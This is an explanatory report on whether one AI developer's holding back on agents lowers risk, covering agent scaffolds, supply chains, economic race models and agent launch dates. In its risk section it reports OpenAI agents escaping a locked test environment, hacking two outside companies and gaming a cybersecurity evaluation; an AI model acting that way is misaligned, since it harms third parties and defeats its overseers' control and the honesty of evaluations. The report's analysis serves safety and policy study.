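# One developer's restraint on AI agents when rivals and open models supply them

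## AI agents, their suppliers and the ways a developer can hold back

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies behind the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, all sell agents. Several Chinese developers also sell them, as do many smaller firms that build on other companies' models. Agents do useful work with little supervision, which also worries many of the people who make them. A leading developer could respond by stopping selling or building agents, whatever its competitors do. Whether that would lower the risk or just send customers elsewhere depends a good deal on how companies make agents and who supplies which part.

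An AI agent can act on its own, while a chatbot gives answers that a person then acts on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, says that a chatbot mostly does damage when someone acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. The index includes only systems that have write access to a computer, choose among tools and can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on control, with the user setting the goal and the agent working out the means, which it can change along the way.

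Some products combine agent and non-agent features. ChatGPT's single chat window covers everything from plain answers to unsupervised actions on the web, so a developer that promised to offer "no agents" would have to define "agent" before anyone could check the promise.

### One task through the loop

Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The request goes first to the scaffold (Bolin calls it the "harness"), the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold assembles a much longer text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools (one runs commands on the user's machine, another keeps a plan up to date), the folders the agent may change, the current working folder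 and, at the end, the user's request.

The model's reply is also text. In Bolin's example, it contains brief reasoning about the diagram and a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request, only a message that the diagram is in place. The user then complains that the bike shed is missing, and the loop starts again with the whole history attached. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the scaffold also condenses the history before it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in.

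The model only produces text, and an ordinary program carries out the commands in it. That program is easy to get. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex scaffold, and a user can connect it to any service that accepts requests in the same format.

### Training, open weights and time horizons

The model is the expensive part of an agent. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for success at tasks, to teach it to act over many steps. RL's gains have come in tasks where a computer can check the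 answer, such as coding and mathematics. RL is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Customers reach most frontier models through a programming interface (API), which lets the developer monitor use and cut it off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. Others can also reproduce some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

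Agents are usually measured by their task time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

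*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models at about a work week, doubling around every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that stood still for six months would face competing models with roughly three times the time horizon.

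That threefold gap probably overstates the practical disadvantage. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Naam also argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A customer with messy work may have less reason to leave a lagging supplier than the benchmark suggests.

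### Who supplies which part

Several companies usually stand between a model and the person whom an agent affects. Reed and colleagues start the chain with the developer, which trains the model. Deployers then adapt it for a particular use, typically on cloud infrastructure, and there may be several in a row. The user comes next and is often a firm such as a bank. The recipient comes last and experiences the agent's actions without having helped produce them. The European Union's AI Act divides the suppliers slightly differently, into providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems and deployers, and its term "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

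HubSpot, a business-software company, offers Breeze agents that run only on OpenAI's models, for example. HubSpot supplies the scaffold and templates, and business customers fill in the templates and deploy the agents. Customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the agents. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its own ChatGPT Agent.

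Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the frontier companies and Chinese developers run their own models. If a single developer withdrew, it would therefore affect many products besides its own. But nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among model providers, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Customers of those nine may be able to switch suppliers by changing little more than a setting, whereas HubSpot would have to rework its product. Their index describes the market at the end of 2025 and leaves out agents that only write code, so these counts are a rough guide to how easily customers could switch today.

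### Four places to hold back

A developer can decline to sell an agent product, block tool access through its API, skip training its model for long tasks, or decide not to release the model. Each choice leaves customers and rivals with different options.

The mildest step is to drop the agent product but keep selling the model, which customers can fit with a scaffold from another source. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source scaffold, including Codex. METR routinely combines models and scaffolds in this way. To test a new model, it picks a scaffold, which may be Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and adjusts it until spurious failures stop. If a firm sells only a strong reasoning model, others may therefore turn it into an agent within days. The firm then loses the product revenue and its say over the scaffold's safeguards, while its model still does an agent's work.

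A developer could go further and remove tool access from its API. This feature lets a customer list the tools available to an agent and returns tool requests in a fixed format that a program can carry out. Without it, a determined customer could still describe the tools in ordinary instructions, ask for commands in plain text and write a short program to extract them. The result would probably be clumsier and less reliable, though testing would be needed to show how much performance would survive. The developer could also ban this workaround in its terms and check traffic for it, but to the developer, a program that runs the commands can look much like a person copying them by hand. Customers who want to avoid the workaround can buy tool access from a rival.

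Leaving out training for long tasks is harder to get around, because a scaffold cannot supply a skill the model lacks. Customers could still give the model short jobs, or split long ones into pieces and supervise how the pieces fit together. They could not easily retrain a closed model, but they could retrain an open-weight one with enough computing power, and rivals would go on training their own models. The restriction is also hard to define. Developers use RL on mathematics and code to make models reason well, and much of an agent's work is code, so a firm that trains "only for reasoning" has already done some of the training an agent needs.

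If a developer withholds a model altogether, customers cannot build on it and outside distillers have no outputs to copy. Both must use older models or go to another supplier. Releasing the model only through an API is a halfway position, because the developer can later withdraw access, which it cannot do with published weights. The developer's staff can still run a withheld model as an agent, including on the research that leads to its successor.

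### The risks said to grow with autonomy

The main arguments for restraint concern misuse, loss of control, accidents at scale and faster AI research. One developer's absence would not affect all four in the same way.

Misuse is the most familiar risk. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An attacker needs only one willing supplier or one downloaded model, so a developer that leaves the market reduces this risk only to the extent that its agents were more useful to attackers than whatever is still available.

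In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The same report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems were not capable of this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The incident does not meet the report's definition, but it makes the earlier judgement look dated. Because the agents were in testing at the time, a decision to stop selling agents would not have prevented the break-ins.

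An agent can cause an accident without being attacked or escaping. Because it chooses its own means, its actions can surprise the firm that uses it. Reed and colleagues point out that it may mistake a correlation for a cause or bring in an untrustworthy sub-agent. When most agents run on three families of models, a safety fault in one family can appear in many products at once. A single developer's restraint could prevent some accidents if customers gave up the riskier uses, but it could lead to others if they moved to a less reliable agent.

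The last risk is that agents speed up AI research itself, perhaps to the point of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People still directed the work. The scores come from Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, so a developer could withdraw every agent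 it sells without reducing this risk.

### Two rival claims

Supporters of unilateral restraint, in which one developer holds back without any assurance that others will follow, claim that it removes risk. They say that the developer's agents can no longer be misused or fail, and that rivals have one less leader to chase and copy. Some researchers go further and argue for building no agents at all.

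The opposing claim is that restraint only moves use and leadership to other suppliers, who may be less careful. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took roughly this view in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear that a lone slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. The signatories know the industry from the inside, but they are making a forecast about a competition they take part in, and their employers would lose out if waiting proved to be a mistake.

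If restraint by a leading developer removes risk, total use of agents should fall or the frontier should advance more slowly. If it only relocates risk, the developer's lost customers should soon switch to other suppliers and a rival should take the lead. Much depends on the leakage rate, which is how much of the use one supplier gives up moves to others, as a share. Both claims could be partly right, since customers might switch within weeks while the frontier still slows. No leading developer has given up agents altogether, so the evidence comes from smaller steps, such as a delayed release or a paused training run.

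## Economic models of one firm slowing alone

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the leakage rate. Suppose customers use 100 units of AI agents a year. One developer supplies 30 of them at a risk of 1 per unit, and its rivals, which take less care, supply the other 70 at a risk of 1.5 per unit. Total risk is 30 × 1 + 70 × 1.5, or 135.

If the careful developer stops selling agents and 80% of its use moves to rivals, they supply 94 units and total risk rises to 141. If 60% moves, they supply 88 units and total risk falls to 132. The break-even leakage rate is two thirds, the careful developer's risk per unit divided by its rivals' (1 ÷ 1.5). A larger market share increases the gain or loss but doesn't change the break-even rate. If the rivals were equally careful, restraint would lower total risk at any leakage below 100%. If their agents were twice as risky as the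 careful developer's, more than half of the abandoned use would have to disappear for restraint to lower total risk. A developer that believes it is much safer than its rivals therefore has the weakest case for leaving the market on its own.

The calculation treats every unit of use as average, but an attacker is more likely than a cautious bank to switch suppliers. Its larger omission is the pace of research, because it covers a single year at a fixed risk per unit. Money from customers who leave can fund a rival's next model, but rivals also lose a leader to chase and copy. Either effect could easily outweigh a change of six units in 135.

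### From patent races to AI races

Economists have modelled research races since the 1970s, at first for patents. Models of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, and so can letting the teams know more about each other.

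In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects that succeeding would leave it worse off. In some versions of the model, giving a firm a way to commit itself to a course of action can improve the outcome.

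These papers explain why firms race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also calculates what happens when one firm slows and the others respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three identical AI companies, or "labs", during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever it chooses.

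A catastrophe, which here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, destroys every lab's future earnings, whichever lab causes it. Having a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at all later capability levels to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous levels, but it also spends longer at each level on the way. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", V.

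Against this stands a commercial prize. Gan awards it by a logit contest, a standard formula for turning differences in performance into odds. If lab n finishes at month Tₙ, its probability of winning is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) ÷ [e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N)].

Here N is the number of labs and κ measures how strongly the market rewards finishing early. At κ = 0, every lab has the same chance of winning regardless of when it finishes. At very high values, the first to finish almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

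### The hurdle for one more month

Consider a lab that is thinking about one more month of delay. Its own work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces the total by only V/N. The lab pays for this in two ways. It receives its earnings later, which costs the monthly discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. Delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying through by N gives the racing hurdle:

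V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow together, so the full reduction in hazard counts and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only remaining drawback is that the prize comes later, so the threshold for slowing falls to V ≥ r.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of total earnings, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule common to all three labs, a cut of 0.25 points is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

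Racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% probability. Research nearly stops under this rule, and the labs finish only because their computing power keeps doubling. If the rule can delay them by no more than 12 months, they spend 7.7% on research and the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a delay of several years, which may be more than any government or industry would accept.

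### One lab holds back

Gan then fixes one lab at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response. The table gives the results. For comparison, all three labs start at a 50% research share, with a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, all labs restrained | One lab's share of the full reduction |
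|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan stresses that this reduction is small compared with what a common rule would achieve. Still, one company's decision lowers the probability by 18 percentage points, and its rivals slow down rather than speed up. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula would give a probability of about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

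That response could also go the other way. When one lab steps back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for care. But with one competitor fading, the contest comes closer to an even match between two, where a small head start counts for more, and that is a reason for haste. For small steps away from equal speeds, Gan shows that the rivals slow if

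Π/B > N(N−2),

where Π is the prize and B is what every surviving lab earns regardless. Below that value they speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so a very small step back provokes no response at all. Only the larger steps in the table make the rivals slow. The frontier already has more than three serious developers, counting the Chinese ones, and Gan gives the restraint figures only for three. With five, a modest slowdown by one lab could well make the others go faster.

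The labs could not solve the problem by all promising to slow down, either. At the low speed the common rule sets, each lab would still gain by breaking the promise, because one more month of delay is worth far less than the racing hurdle requires. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, and covers agreements between countries in a companion paper.

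### If every lab published everything

In this model, the race slows without any rule if each lab immediately publishes every capability finding. All labs then work from a single shared frontier. A lab that does more research brings every lab's finishing date forward by the same amount, so it gains no head start and the contest no longer rewards speed. Its research also raises the hazard on the shared frontier. The effects on hazard and timing are now in the same proportion, so the lab weighs them as the whole industry would. The hurdle drops from Nr + κ(N−1)π to r, and total research effort falls to the level under the common rule.

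Actual releases don't fully meet the conditions for Gan's result. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, which restores part of the race. Labs also keep some research secret, which gives them a private incentive to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out of the model. Open-weight releases usually share less than the result requires, because developers can keep their training methods secret. The result therefore gives little reason to expect today's open-weight models to slow anyone down.

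### When rivals can answer

Labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, but a real company can slow down, watch what its competitors do and change its mind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, models two firms that can do this. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

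In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at the smaller rate β with its rival's. They compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind hurries to catch up, while a firm that is ahead may wait for it. Once the firms are level, they advance with the safety threshold, unless they are already so far above it that waiting is no longer profitable.

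An equilibrium is a pattern in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous a race from the threshold would be.

- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is impossible. Either firm would do better by breaking away, even if the other followed.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
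- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing pattern is not. A firm gains by keeping to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows.

In the middle range, which is the most relevant to a firm considering restraint, the result of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has reached the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival intends to pace after catching up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until the rival draws level, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing earns only about 1.5% less, but a profit-maximising firm that expects its rival to race will still choose to race.

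The effect of stopping also depends on whether the firm leads or follows. In this model, only the more capable firm creates danger, so a follower that stops does not directly reduce it. Stopping may even increase the danger, because a leader is less willing to wait for a rival that takes longer to catch up. In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab contributes equally to the hazard. The effect of a real follower's restraint probably falls somewhere between the two, and it should be larger where the concern is accidents or misuse than where the concern is the most advanced system.

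Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, while secrecy works against it. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed delay, until it releases the product. A firm that breaks an understanding can therefore run at full speed for the whole delay before the other notices. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Pacing fails at any delay when the effective hazard is low, and can hold at any delay when it is high. In the middle range, if the hazard also stays below (1−g)α however far the firms get ahead of safety, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

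A developer that keeps building but withholds its models from the market therefore gives its rivals less reason to trust it, because they see less of its progress. The extension also assumes that a model poses no danger before release, which is hard to defend after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

Knowing more about rivals reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model but raises it in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the latter, teams decide only once, and a team that learns it is behind may take more risks to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to reward restraint or respond to a breach. Openness therefore seems to help mainly when companies can still adjust their speed and have something to gain by cooperating.

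### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the public argument relies on a simpler model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race this way, whether between companies or between the United States and China. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) makes this case at length. It lists five conditions for such a coordination failure, including that each side gains more by defecting and that agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five and is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. The paper is a preliminary working paper, and it models the decision as a choice between two options, which leaves out most of the partial slowdowns that companies have tried.

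*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the prisoner's dilemma label. In its model, winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI stays under control is worth −W. There is a probability q that the winner loses control, in which case everyone loses D. If neither side builds, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gains and losses from the race cancel out and each side has an expected payoff of −qD.

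A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1−q)W − qD. This beats the zero from a joint pause only if

q < W/(W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Joint restraint is then stable, because neither side wants to break it while the other keeps to it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at a 10% risk. If the two are equal in size, it comes at 50%. Several heads of leading AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more, or called it more than negligible, so the essay concludes that an agreement could hold on these leaders' own view of the risk.

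Pausing alone is still the worse choice. If the rival builds, building yields −qD and pausing yields −(1−q)W − qD, where q is the risk of disaster, D is the harm from disaster and W is the value of winning. Pausing is therefore worse for any q below 1. The essay is about whether an agreement could hold, and it identifies verification and assurance as the hard part. How much assurance a side needs depends on the payoffs. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20%, pausing is the better choice when the probability that the other side will pause is above 44%. At a 12% risk, just past the point where pausing becomes the better response to a rival that pauses, the threshold is 81%.

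The essay quotes two writers who think restraint would break down. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing ahead would be too easy and too tempting for any arms-control arrangement to last. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, since a side that secretly builds a controllable AI wins. The essay correctly replies that the formula for the change-over does not include how bad losing is. But how bad losing is does affect how much trust a side needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% in the example above rises to 62%. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, though it does not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

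Others question what the decision-makers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. One reader of the essay pointed out that building quickly could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large, and that a rival's victory might not be so bad if the rival shares most of one's values. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium. The disagreement is over how large q is, how to weigh disaster against victory and whether rivals can check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh's more elaborate model leads to much the same conclusion. A self-interested firm gains by slowing against a rival that never slows only in the highest of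 their three ranges, and then only for a while.

### Scenarios about research, not sales

The 18 months and the 75% in Gan's model come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario. The speed of the race is also an input, because Gan sets κ so that racing labs choose to devote half their computing power to research. A common rule achieves less when the starting risk is lower. If full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of this risk of 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, the calibration no longer works, because impatience and the sharing of risk would lead labs to devote more than half their computing power to research even without a prize. The model's ranking of a common rule above one lab's restraint is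 therefore more believable than any of its exact figures.

More important for AI agents, the model is about the speed of research and barely covers sales. Since the safety share is fixed, computing power that a lab takes out of research goes to its customers. Gan's restrained lab therefore serves more customers than before, whereas a developer that gives up agent products serves fewer and may do as much research as ever. The labs' payoffs don't include service revenue, and no lab's computing power depends on it, so the leakage rate is in effect zero.

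Gan's formulas can be used to make a rough estimate of what leakage might do. Suppose the restrained lab's entire third of the industry's computing power passes to its two rivals, which keep spending half of what they have on research. Each rival then has 50% more computing power, but because of diminishing returns, their finishing time falls only from 18 months to about 16. If the first lab's part of the danger disappears when it stops, the probability of catastrophe is about 66%, down from the original 75%. But the danger may belong to the race as a whole, so that two labs carry all the danger that three carried before. In that case, the probability is about 79%, higher than it was without restraint.

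The check assumes that the remaining labs do not slow down, which may be too pessimistic, because each lab has less to gain from speed when it has fewer rivals. When Gan runs the model with two labs from the start, they spend 11% of their computing power on research and face a 53% risk, even though the two of them account for all of the danger. A developer that leaves the market could in principle do more good than one that stays and slows down, provided nobody takes its place, but in the market for agents someone may well do so.

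The firms in these models respond only to payoffs. The models omit staff who might quit in protest, and voters or regulators who might take a rival's pause as proof that slowing is possible. A company that holds back at its own expense also shows that it takes the danger seriously, which might lead a competitor to revise its estimate of the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that could move an industry from the lowest range into the middle one. The pause could equally fail to persuade competitors if they read it as a sign of technical trouble or as marketing.

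### People and language models in a toy race

There is a little evidence on whether players respond to restraint with restraint. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play a development race that people had played in an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step, worth one unit of progress, and an unsafe step, worth one and a half. The unsafe step also has a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other company does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. But the winner may then lose everything in a setback, with a probability that rises with the share of its steps that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on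 the version of the game.

The study compared 420 records of play from seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people took the unsafe step 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Behaviour varied widely among the human players but stayed within a narrow range for most of the models.

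Little can be inferred from these figures about how AI systems would run a company. In five of the seven models, describing the company's executive as very willing rather than very unwilling to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also tested how well a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time, so a plausible move is weak evidence of a strategy. In races with three to five players, the two models tested did not become steadily less safe as rivals joined. This result doesn't properly test Gan's prediction that labs race harder when there are more of them, because the payoffs changed with the number of players.

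The human results are more useful here. The best predictor of a person's next move was the opponent's last move, and people tended to take an unsafe step after their opponent did. People who had fallen behind also took more risks than people who were ahead. Both patterns favour a company that slows alone, because its rivals would see a safe move and be ahead, and both were associated with less risk-taking. But these are correlations from an exploratory analysis. The players also had no customers to lose, and the setback in this game hits only the winner, so one player's haste could not ruin another.

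## The 2025 turn to coding agents and computer use

Between October 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all turned agents from demonstrations into products. Because none of them held back, the period offers no direct test of restraint. But the gap between the first supplier's launch and the second's gives a rough idea of how long customers would have waited if the first had never launched.

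### Ten months of launches

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to release a computer-use feature. Its public beta, opened on 22 October 2024, let developers direct Claude to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and at times error-prone. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when it worked from screenshots alone, and the next-best system scored 7.8%. Six companies, including the delivery firm DoorDash and the coding platform Replit, were already trying the feature.

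*Introducing Gemini 2.0*, by Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and his colleagues, presented two prototype agents that December. Project Mariner worked inside the Chrome browser and was available only to trusted testers, while Jules wrote code.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that fills in forms or orders groceries through its own browser. At first, only American subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could use it, according to the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025). On 24 February Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code, which works from a programmer's terminal. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes how the tool reads and edits files, runs tests and submits the finished changes.

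The next entrant was a startup, Butterfly Effect. It released an early preview of Manus on 5 March and called it the world's first general-purpose agent product, according to Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down!* (2025). The company had not trained its own frontier model. Fortune (2025) reported that co-founder Ji Yichao said Manus relied on Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

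Coding agents then arrived in quick succession. OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal, on 16 April, according to a company update cited by Visual Studio Magazine (2025). A cloud version of Codex followed on 16 May. Three days later Microsoft announced a coding agent for the code-hosting site GitHub, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that everyone seemed to be launching one. On 20 May Google opened Jules to the public without a waiting list, as its product director Kathy Korevec (2025) announced in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*.

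On 17 July OpenAI combined Operator and deep research, its tool for compiling long reports, into ChatGPT agent. Willison (2025) noted that Jules left beta on 6 August.

### The wait for a second supplier

The table counts days from the first public release or preview of each type of product. Cloud coding agents have their own row because there was a smaller race to release them, but the broader row above also includes them.

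| Product | First supplier | Second supplier | Third supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer or browser use | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | OpenAI, 93 days later | Google, prototype for trusted testers only |
| Coding agents from frontier developers | Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | OpenAI, 51 days later | Google, 85 days later |
| Cloud coding agents | OpenAI, 16 May 2025 | Microsoft, 3 days later | Google, 4 days later |
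| General-purpose agents | Manus, 5 March 2025 | Genspark, about six weeks later at most | OpenAI, 134 days later |

The date for Genspark, an American startup, comes from Sacra's investor-research note *Manus at $90M/year*, which reports that the company was earning revenue by mid-April. Based on these dates, if the first supplier had been absent, customers would have waited between three days and three months.

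Some customers would have waited longer, because the products were not equivalent. Anthropic sold computer use to developers through its API, while Operator was a website for subscribers in one country. OpenAI promised developers access to Operator's model "soon", so they waited more than 93 days for a second supplier. When ChatGPT agent launched in July, it was also unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

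The wait for coding agents may have been shorter than the table indicates. Replit already had an agent in October 2024, four months before Claude Code, and was using Claude to build a feature for it. Programmers could therefore buy a coding agent from a startup before any of the three frontier developers sold one.

But several of these startups depended on the frontier developers' models. If Anthropic had refused only to sell its own agents, Manus could still have launched on Claude. If Anthropic had also withheld the model, Manus would have needed Qwen or another supplier, and its launch might have been later or less impressive. The gaps in the table are therefore a better guide to the effect of dropping an agent product than of withholding a model.

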